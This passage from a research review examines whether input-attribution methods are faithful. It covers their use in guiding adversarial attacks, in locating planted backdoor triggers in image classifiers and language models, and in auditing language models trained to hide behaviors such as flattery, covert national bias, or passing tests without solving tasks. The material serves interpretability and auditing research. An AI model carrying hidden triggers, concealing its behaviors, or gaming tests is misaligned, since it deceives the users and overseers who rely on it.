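In a second test, which depended only on the order of the scores, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B scored 79.6% using gradient saliency and 81.7% using the new method, compared with 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores. With 95% gone, gradient saliency fell to 10.1% and AT2 to 36.2%, while the new method scored 51.2%. A crude ranking is therefore enough to find text that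 doesn't matter, but a search that can change only one or two tokens must find the ones that matter most, which takes a much better ranking.

The new method, attention bias optimization, adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the raw attention that every layer gives to token $i$. It then looks for the values that minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1. The first term rewards extra attention that makes the answer more likely, and the second penalizes extra attention in general. Tokens that end up with high values count as important. This requires a separate optimization for every answer token, and the results vary between runs. It also measures the effect of attending more to a token, which may differ from the effect of replacing it.

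One experiment by Zhang and colleagues resembled a guided attack with a single edit. They took 5,000 neutral prompts, replaced the highest-scoring token in each with the word "negative", and counted how often the model continued in a negative tone. The rate was 53.6% without any edit, 69.3% when AT2 chose the token, 80.2% with TokenSHAP and 89.7% with the new method. The new method had also done best on the password test, which supports the view that accuracy helps. But AT2 had beaten TokenSHAP at every length on the password test and did clearly worse here. The experiment also had no control that put "negative" in a random position, and that edit alone might have shifted the tone considerably.

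### Explaining failures on benchmarks

Attributions can also be applied to known failures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they tried to find the first wrong token and a better alternative, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the prompt. Using the difference avoids the problem with logits described earlier.

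Most failures did not fit this format. The researchers required that swapping in the alternative token would put the model back on a correct path, and that the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. Between 17% and 21% of failures in instruction following, coding and agent tasks met both conditions, compared with 41% in mathematics. The most common reason for exclusion was that no suitable alternative existed, as one might expect when a mistake develops over many steps.

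In a closer analysis of 57 suitable failures, none from agent tasks, a heatmap of the prompt alone explained 34, or 60%. If that share held for all the suitable failures on the same three benchmarks, heatmaps would explain about one failure in seven. Tracing the scores through the model's layers explained some of the others, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. An arithmetic error has no obvious cause in any one word of the prompt. In one case, the model correctly began writing the value of $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit.

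Even the 60% partly measures plausibility, because people judged whether a heatmap explained the failure. Two annotators initially agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematical ones and 47% of the coding ones. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on coding cases rose to 88%.

A masking test gives better evidence of faithfulness. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With their main method, which uses a modified form of gradient times input, they had to mask 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded. With plain gradients, they had to mask 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. More accurate scores made this small search faster, but without a comparison to masking in random order, we can't tell how much either method improved on chance. The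 test also counts any new first choice as a success, even a wrong one.

In the most common account, the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, which is a problem for guided search. For example, a model told to avoid commas wrote one anyway, and the word "commas" in its instructions had not made the comma less likely. A search that changes high-scoring words first would reach such a word late, even if the scores were perfectly faithful. It is better suited to cases where an irrelevant word has too much influence, which were also common, especially in coding and agent tasks.

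### Does attention explain the failures?

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnGCG* that adding an attention term to the objective of a prompt search raised its average success rate on seven models from 64.3% to 70.6%. This result doesn't establish that attention explains why the models fail.

Part of the case is that attention to the added text and the success rate both rose as the search went on. Any two quantities that grow with the number of steps will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. High attention in the texts that the new search finds is also expected, because the new term rewards it.

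The higher success rate is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the search. But an extra term could also help by moving the search out of dead ends, a known weakness of GCG. Adding a term for some other internal quantity would test this explanation. High attention to a position also doesn't necessarily mean that the word there matters, as the dispute over attention weights showed.

Intervening directly on attention is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues put three conflicting passwords in one prompt, the model favored the first. Increasing attention to the second raised its probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer.

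They also tried this on real mistakes. In one problem, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop, when the correct answer is 60%. Increasing attention to the word "remaining" fixed the mistake. The same approach fixed 45 of 50 problems that the model had got wrong.

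However, the researchers selected problems in which the model seemed to have misread something, and they chose by hand which words should get more attention. They report no control in which they increased attention to other words. The extra attention might also have compensated for a fault other than too little attention to those words.

A sharper test would start with a text that makes the model fail and a similar one that doesn't. Researchers could run the model on the first text while forcing its attention weights to match those from the second. If the failure disappeared, it must have depended on the change in attention. Otherwise, the words that differ between the texts must be able to cause the failure without that change.

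## Do attributions reveal faults that were planted in a model?

Researchers can test attributions by planting a fault in a model, because they then know in advance much of what the model depends on. In an ordinary model, they have to estimate this. For example, they can train an image classifier to label any photo with a certain sticker as a bullfrog, then confirm that adding the sticker changes the prediction. Such a fault is called a trojan or backdoor, and the feature that sets it off, here the sticker, is its trigger. A faithful attribution should give the sticker a high score.

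Locating a trigger within an input is a different task from discovering an unknown trigger. A red teamer who already has an input that sets off the fault only needs the attribution to identify the part of the input responsible. If nobody suspects the fault, the red teamer may have no such input, and an attribution can't give a high score to a trigger that the input doesn't contain.

### Stickers in photographs

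Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 labels. The triggers were of three kinds:

- Four were stickers, such as a smiley face or a green star.
- Four were styles that changed the look of the whole image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Four were everyday objects. A photo with a fork in it, for example, became a "cicada".

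Each sticker or style appeared in about one in 3,000 training images. For each object, the researchers relabeled about one in 1,500 training images. The stickers and styles then changed the model's label for 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects changed it for 31% to 43%.

They tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that each contained one of the stickers. For each image, they measured the correlation between the attribution scores and a mask that was 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp outlines without using the model.

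Only occlusion, which scores parts of an image by covering them, consistently beat the edge detector on both classifiers tested. Five other methods, including gradient saliency and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the other ten, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, did not.

This is a poor result for methods that were given images containing the trigger, but correlation with the mask is a stricter test than a guided search needs. The sticker covered about 8% of the image. If an attribution gave a score of 1 to a quarter of the sticker and 0 to everything else, its correlation with the mask would be only 0.48, yet a search that followed it would start in the right place. The classifier may also recognize a smiley face by its eyes and mouth, in which case a faithful attribution should not mark the whole sticker.

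Occlusion may have an advantage here because it scores blocks of pixels, and the mask is a block. But its success also fits the view that a score should measure the same kind of change it is used to predict. Covering the sticker removes the trigger, while changing a single pixel hardly affects it.

### Backgrounds and hospital tags

Attributions did better when the planted fault involved a larger part of the image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photos in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned to use the background.

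The study used structural similarity to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the attribution on the background. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on a second measure, but this measure is partly circular. It weights the ideal map by the method's own scores for the background without an animal, so a method can score well just by being consistent. The two methods that did worst on the first measure had the highest scores on this one.

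*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated this kind of experiment and found that a variant of integrated gradients marked the planted background better than the original did. The variant had also done better on faithfulness tests. We would expect this if faithfulness helps locate faults, but the comparison involves only two methods.

People did not make full use of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the attributions for the faulty model highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models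 with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were visibly wrong.

These participants saw images that contained the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also covers images that don't contain it. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one label. The tasks were to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and identify dog breeds.

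A model counted as faulty if adding the planted signal changed its prediction to that label for more than 85% of other images, and as normal if this happened for fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely attributions for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. Each pair gives the figure for a model that relied on the tag, then the figure for a normal model. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient method.

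| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The attributions marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photos, the gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal model than for the faulty one. A red teamer who saw only the first figure in each pair would conclude that these methods locate the fault well. Part of the similarity may come from the tag's sharp edges, which would also explain why an edge detector was hard to beat. In a guided search, a false alarm like this would only waste queries.

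None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' attributions for ordinary images, to imitate a user who has no tagged images. If the attributions look alike, the user can't detect the fault from them. The researchers conclude that the methods fail this test, but their figures are less clear. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which they describe elsewhere as weak. The attributions therefore did differ, but those of any two separately trained models might differ as much, and a user with one model has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown faults.

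In a second user study, with 200 participants, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible faults. SmoothGrad seems to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only median below 3 came from participants who had been warned and saw results from TCAV. TCAV tests whether a model uses a concept that the user names in advance, and is not an attribution method.

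### Trigger words

Attributions are better at locating a planted word. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) planted short, meaningless tokens as triggers in BERT and scored each word by combining attention with gradients. In film-review sentences that contained a trigger, the trigger's score stood out clearly.

Such a trigger is useful for studying guided search because only the target model has learned to rely on it. Lists of important words from other models would not include it, and a rule based on parts of speech would not pick it out. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one trigger, and removing it is the only single change that restores the correct label. Trying words in random order takes 10.5 tries on average to reach the trigger, compared with one try for a ranking that puts it first. Most of that advantage would have to come from information about the target model.

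Trigger tokens might score highly only because strange tokens do so in any model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models containing a trojan with clean models, which serve as a control. In certain attention heads, trigger tokens received much more attention and much higher attribution scores in the models with a trojan. However, the trigger was known to draw attention away from other words in those heads, so the result doesn't show that attention averaged over the whole model would work as well.

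A part of the model that responds to a trigger may also have little influence on what the model does next. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word phrase, looking for features inside the model rather than important words in the prompt. In one setting, the best features detected the French and German triggers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946. But strengthening a single feature caused the model to continue up to 95% of prompts without a trigger in French, compared with 7% in German. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little German in training.

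Some triggers have no specific location in the text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a classifier with an ordinary trigger word, and the scores concentrated on that word. When the trigger was instead the length of the text, the scores rose around and after the point where the text became long enough. A red teamer might conclude that those words mattered, when any other words would have had the same effect. The paper treats the scores only as a clue and uses controlled changes to the input to identify the cause.

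### Triggers missing from the data

Casper and colleagues argue that a method tied to a fixed dataset can never reveal a failure if the dataset doesn't contain its trigger. If the dataset does contain the trigger, they say, checking which images the model gets wrong may work as well as studying attributions. This is a strong objection to looking for unknown faults by browsing heatmaps. It doesn't apply when ordinary inputs already show the fault, as with the generic question words that Mudrakarta and colleagues found.

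A guided search isn't tied to a dataset, because it creates new inputs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attributions have helped to find bugs by guiding local searches for adversarial text. HotFlip's estimate can even rank words that are not yet in the text. Suppose a model's output is

$$f = s + 10t,$$

where $s$ depends on the ordinary words and $t$ is 1 if a trigger word is present and 0 if not. The slope with respect to $t$ is 10 even in a clean text, so the gradient points straight to the missing word.

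Now suppose that the fault needs two trigger words:

$$f = s + 10\,t_1 t_2$$

The slope with respect to $t_1$ is $10t_2$, which is zero until the second word is present. The gradient is correct, since adding either word alone does nothing, but it can't guide the search until one of the words appears by chance. Real networks may respond a little to part of a trigger, although someone who plants a fault can train the model not to.

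Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that create new images. Most start with an image, or with a network that generates images, and adjust it until the classifier strongly predicts the target label. They then asked 1,000 people to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For each tool, 100 people saw only its images, and another 100 saw images from all nine. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the most successful tools and for all nine together.

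| Tool | Stickers | Styles | Objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that activate the target label's neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches from an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural images that resemble such patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

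People could often identify a sticker or an object from images made without any example of the trigger, but not a style. They chose from eight options, which is much easier than naming an unknown trigger, so these results overstate how well the tools would work in practice. A 2024 competition set a new record on the same benchmark, but *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that helping people to diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

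Many of these tools follow gradients, as do many of the attribution methods that struggled to mark a sticker. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but their results don't contradict each other, because a search can take hundreds of small steps and measure its progress after each one, while a heatmap shows the gradient at a single image.

Text searches for a planted failure often find a different one. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, participants received language models and the outputs that planted triggers would produce, then tried to reconstruct the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding the true triggers was much harder than finding other text that produced the same outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best similarity to the true triggers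 at about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

A red teamer would count these searches as successes if the goal were to find any failure, but not if it were to learn what the model was taught. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate step that rewords and perturbs each candidate to tell planted triggers from other adversarial text.

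Another approach is to let the model produce the candidate triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner extracts memorized training text from a suspect model and ranks recurring strings partly by their effect on attention. Attention can help only if the trigger is among those strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a planted fault related to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the fault, and that text would not have triggered it.

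### Hidden behaviors in language models

Recent auditing experiments plant broader faults, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country's interests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 such behaviors and not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

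The interpretability tools in the experiment read or changed the model's internal activity, for example by listing active features or having a second model describe the activity in words. None of the tools tested was an input attribution, so the experiment can't show whether attributions help. It does compare searches with and without information from inside the model.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used another model to write many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the average by more than three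 points.

Accurate information did not always help the investigator. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the tasks. The tool that lists active features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. The teams' tools included feature lists, so that result isn't evidence about attributions either.

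### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which may make them easier to find than real bugs. If so, a method that finds a planted sticker may still miss subtler natural faults, while failure to mark the sticker suggests that the method would miss those faults too.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method affects detection. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they matched how often the models showed the quirk, but interpretability tools still detected it much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data,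 which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. These tools read internal activity rather than compute attributions, so the planting method might affect attributions differently.

A planted fault can use parts of the model that already serve another purpose. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers that switch the output language used attention heads that already represented that language. A search for strange, isolated parts of the model could miss such a fault.

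In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied natural faults directly. They looked for unexpected behavior in language models' responses to real users, then had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The investigator typically ran 5 to 15 such experiments per behavior, choosing the edits by its own judgment, without attributions.

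Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether interpretability tools could help another AI predict which edits would change the behavior. Three tools that had worked on planted quirks did not improve predictions beyond what the AI achieved by reading the conversation. The researchers suggest that a planted quirk shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In a natural fault, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools often described both the cause and the behavior, but one of them explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

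Attributions are meant to measure that link. The experiment excluded deletion scores because they require running the model on edited prompts, which would nearly reveal the answer. Gradient attributions need no edits, so researchers could add them to the same test and check whether they give the parameter names a high score.

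## Can the success of a guided attack measure faithfulness?

Attack success can expose attribution scores that contain no information, but it ranks the remaining methods poorly. Researchers may still infer that a method is more faithful if it leads a search to more failures, because they can easily count successful attacks but can rarely check attributions against a known answer. Some attacks measure nearly the same thing as the faithfulness tests they seem to confirm, and attacks that measure something different often give results that conflict with those tests.

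### When the attack and the test measure the same thing

TextFooler ranks words by deletion score, and comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the top-scoring words. If the test removes a single word, the fall is that word's deletion score, so no other ranking can beat deletion scores on this version of the test. Passing it and guiding a successful attack are therefore not independent evidence that deletion scores are faithful, because both results depend on the effect of removing single words. The attack only adds evidence that words that matter when removed also tend to matter when replaced.

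In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that deletion scores are optimal on two published tests. One checks whether removing the highest-scoring word flips the label, and the other checks how well the scores match the effect of removing each word separately. They also point out that anyone can build a test that a chosen attribution method wins, for example by measuring how close other scores are to the ones that method gives.

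In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are, not how faithful either one is. To demonstrate this, they used three methods to score the words in film reviews for a BERT classifier, then varied the test until each method had come out best.

| How the method scores a word | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test blanks out low-scoring words |
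|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Replaces it with likely alternatives | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| Blanks out the other words | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

In each column, the winning method makes the same kind of change as the test. An attack is another such test that makes synonym swaps or small nudges, so its success rate is evidence only about those changes.

Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Finding failures would count as such a task, but success at it would measure usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example showed that highlights can be useful without being faithful.

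### Different rankings, same attack

An attack that succeeds after a few changes depends only on the top of the ranking. Suppose two methods rank the words of a 20-word review, with the same top three in the same order but the other 17 in opposite orders. If replacing the top three flips the label, both attacks succeed with the same number of replacement queries.

The rankings are nevertheless very different. Of the 190 pairs of words, they agree on the 3 pairs within the top three and the 51 pairs that include one top word, and disagree on the other 136. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore

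$$\tau = \frac{54 - 136}{190} = -0.43.$$

For each of those 136 pairs, at most one method can be right about which word matters more, and the attack provides no evidence about which method that is.

Similar rankings can also lead to very different attacks. Suppose only one of 20 words is vulnerable, and one method ranks it first while another ranks it last but keeps the other 19 words in the same order. The rankings disagree on only 19 of 190 pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.80. But a search using the first ranking reaches the vulnerable word on its first try, while a search using the second reaches it on its twentieth, or never if the rules allow only three changes.

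Zhou and Shah's figures show the same pattern for a film-review classifier. The table gives the share of sentences whose label flipped when they removed the top word, the correlation between each method's ranking and the deletion scores of all the words, and the average share of words they had to remove to flip the label.

| Method | Flips with top word | Correlation with deletion scores | Words removed before a flip |
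|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion scores | 26.4% | 1.00 | 40.6% |
| LIME | 25.5% | 0.53 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 0.37 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 0.37 | 39.6% |
| Gradient saliency | 10.5% | 0.16 | 54.5% |
| Random | 3.4% | 0.00 | 72.3% |

After one removal, deletion scores, LIME and SHAP are within 3.4 points of each other, although their rankings differ widely. Over several removals, LIME needs far fewer words than deletion scores, probably because deletion scores underrate words that duplicate each other. A researcher comparing the methods would therefore choose deletion scores if the attack could remove only one word, but LIME if it could remove more.

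When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, results got worse for all the methods, so accuracy matters to an attack that removes words. But a tie between two methods in an attack is only weak evidence that their scores are similar. LIME and SHAP, which tied in *LimeAttack*, could still differ greatly further down the rankings.

### The smallest change that flips the label

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, built an attack into the faithfulness test to avoid a bias in deletion tests on images. Removing a pixel often means setting it to black, which changes a bright pixel a lot and a dark one hardly at all, so these tests can overlook a dark-colored dog.

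Their robustness-based criterion judges a set of features $S$ by the smallest change within the set that flips the label:

$$\varepsilon_S = \min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

If the set contains the features the model relies on, a small change should be enough. The top-scoring features should therefore have a low $\varepsilon_S$ and the remaining features a high one. Hsieh and colleagues calculate both values for top sets of increasing size and summarize each series by the area under its curve.

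A linear model shows how attacking a feature differs from deleting it. Suppose the label depends on the sign of $3a - 4b + c$, and the input has $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 3$, so the output is 6. To bring the output to zero by changing one feature, an attacker must lower $a$ by 2, raise $b$ by 1.5 or lower $c$ by 6. The easiest feature to attack is therefore $b$, and the gradient sizes (3, 4 and 1) rank all three features correctly for this attack. But the deletion score of $b$ is zero because $b$ is already absent. Some black pixels in an image of a handwritten 7 are like $b$, since turning them white would make the 7 look like a 9.

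On photographs, the criterion and a deletion test gave very different results. The figures are averages over 100 images, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Smallest change within top features | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 45.5 | 276.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.3 | 256.5 |
| Deletion scores | 58.5 | 290.1 |
| SHAP | 60.0 | 143.3 |
| Random | 56.1 | 314.8 |

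SHAP was the best of these on the deletion test but worse than random scores on the robustness-based criterion. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP did best on the deletion test because it picked out pixels that are easy to disrupt but have no visible meaning. Deletion scores did poorly even on the deletion test, perhaps because they were computed by setting pixels to zero, while the test replaced pixels with random values. SHAP and integrated gradients, which also used a zero baseline, did better on the deletion test when the replacement values were closer to zero. On handwritten digits and text, all the methods beat random scores on the robustness-based criterion.

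This criterion has its own circularity. Finding the exact smallest change is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with an attack that follows gradients, which may help gradient attributions do well. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves that scores built from the closest adversarial example can achieve the best possible result. Once the top-ranked features include every feature that this example changes, no other choice of features can do better. A perfect result may therefore show only that the scores describe one attack. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still uses the criterion and includes the same proof. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* adds that the altered inputs in such tests may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which is also a weakness of deletion tests.

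### Do attributions change when the label does?

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use attacks in another way. Their measure, adversarial sensitivity, is how much a text's attributions change when an attack flips the label. They reason that a different output means the model has reasoned differently, so faithful attributions should differ too. The test has five steps:

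1. Search for a similar text that gets a different label. One attack swaps words for near-synonyms under rules based on TextFooler's, another misspells words, and a third changes details such as names, places and numbers.
2. Keep the altered text only if the model gives the new label a probability of at least 70%.
3. Compute attributions for the original and the altered text with the same method.
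4. Compare the two rankings using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that can handle texts with different tokens, and convert the result into a distance, $d = (1 - \tau)/2$. The distance is 0 if the order stays the same and 1 if it reverses.
5. Average the distances for each attack, rank the methods from the largest distance to the smallest, and combine the rankings for the three attacks.

The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. Manna and Sett tested gradients and integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. The last column combines comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with deletion scores.

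| Method | Distance: synonyms, misspellings, names | Place | Place on deletion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.76, 0.76, 0.85 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 0.74, 0.75, 0.86 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.71, 0.70, 0.84 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66, 0.67, 0.86 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 0.53, 0.55, 0.52 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient, not multiplied | 0.17, 0.18, 0.04 | 6 | 4 |

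No method moves more than two places between the two rankings, and their rank correlation is 0.66, though Manna and Sett emphasize the differences. With only six methods, a correlation that high could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that random scores would do fairly well. Two random rankings have a $\tau$ of zero on average, which gives a distance of 0.5. That is well above the plain gradient's distance and close to that of the unmultiplied integrated gradients, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 for both models, all three datasets and all three attacks. Manna and Sett acknowledge that passing the test does not establish faithfulness, but they call it a necessary condition, which would mean that a method that fails is unfaithful.

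A linear model is a counterexample. Suppose the output is $3a + b - 2c$, all three features are 1, and the label is positive because the output is 2. An attacker lowers $a$ to 0.2, which brings the output to −0.4 and flips the label. The gradient is the same before and after, so saliency ranks the features identically and the distance between the two rankings is 0. Saliency fails the test completely, even though it measures exactly how the output responds to each feature.

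Gradient times input does much better, mainly because its scores have signs. The scores start at 3, 1 and −2 for the positive label and become −0.6, −1 and 2 for the new, negative label. Feature $c$ moves from last place to first, although the feature itself doesn't change, because it counted against the old label and counts towards the new one. The distance is 0.67, but it would be 0.33 if both sets of scores described the positive label.

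Similar reversals may explain why several methods in the table have distances well above 0.5. LIME's distances for BERT fell to between 0.54 and 0.68 on a news dataset with four labels, where a word that supported the old label need not count as strongly against the new one. Plain gradient saliency has no signs to reverse, so its low distance may reflect the type of score more than a lack of faithfulness.

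The choice of attacks could also affect the ranking. Manna and Sett left out attacks that use gradients because these might bias the comparison between gradient attributions and other methods. But their synonym attack chooses words by deletion score, and LIME and SHAP also work by removing words.

### Do attributions point to what the attack changed?

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) tested whether attributions can locate an attack after it has succeeded. They divided 112 photographs into regions and attacked up to ten regions of each, one at a time, by slightly changing the pixels until an image classifier labeled the photograph a wolf spider. This produced 608 altered images. Because the attacked region varied between versions of the same photograph, an attribution method couldn't succeed by always highlighting the same object.

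Of the three attribution methods, LIME ranked best on average for how well its highlighted pixels overlapped with the attacked region. Its average rank was 1.36, where 1 is best, compared with 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for gradient saliency. All three found the region much better than chance.

Saliency uses the model's gradients, as the attack did, but it was the worst at locating the attacked region. Gradients can evidently guide an attack very well without being the best explanation of its result. LIME may have had an advantage, though, because it highlights whole patches and the attacked regions were patches too. Pixels outside the region could also affect the new prediction, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would not mark only that region.

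Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, attacked seven malware detectors and a handwritten-digit classifier without using attributions to choose the changes to each input. They then used LIME or SHAP to score the features of each altered input, and counted a change as helpful if the changed feature's score was evidence against the true label.

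On average, most of the changes were helpful in only 55% of the altered inputs (from 33% to 97% across the eight models), and 36% of all changes seemed to push the model towards the correct label. A change might seem unhelpful because it was useless or because the attributions were wrong. Amich and Eshete mostly blame the attack, which is plausible because nothing steered it towards useful features, but they also note that LIME and SHAP are imperfect.

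They then repeated the attacks, changing only features that LIME or SHAP had scored as supporting the true label. This lowered the models' accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. On one malware dataset, it cut the accuracy of all five detectors to between 0% and 1.4%.

The attributions for these five detectors seem to differ in faithfulness, though they should be about equally faithful if attack success measured it. The share of altered inputs with mostly helpful changes was 99% for a decision tree, 96% for a linear model and only 49% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For the random forest, 51% of the changes seemed to support the true label afterwards, although the attack succeeded every time.

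LIME may have been wrong about the random forest, as Amich and Eshete suggest, because it fits a linear formula to a model that is far from linear. Or the features may interact, so that the effect of a change depends on which others the attacker has already made. In either case, the attack success rate did not reflect the difference. The high shares for the other models are also partly circular, because LIME was used both to select the features and to evaluate the changes.

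### Comparing attack cost with faithfulness across methods

A direct test of the reverse inference would run the same attack with many attribution methods and compare its efficiency with a separate measure of each method's faithfulness. No one appears to have published such a study. The closest is *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which applied the robustness-based criterion to text and also measured comprehensiveness. It tested eight methods on BERT and nine on an LSTM, with 200 texts from each of three datasets.

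Their figures imply the following rank correlations between the two measures, excluding random scores. A positive correlation means methods whose top words needed smaller changes to flip the label also tended to do better on comprehensiveness.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.45 |

For BERT, the two measures agreed only weakly. For the LSTM, the methods that did best on one tended to do worst on the other. With so few methods, only the correlation of −0.75 is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the methods beat random scores on both measures, so both measures separated informative scores from random ones, but they differed on which methods were best.

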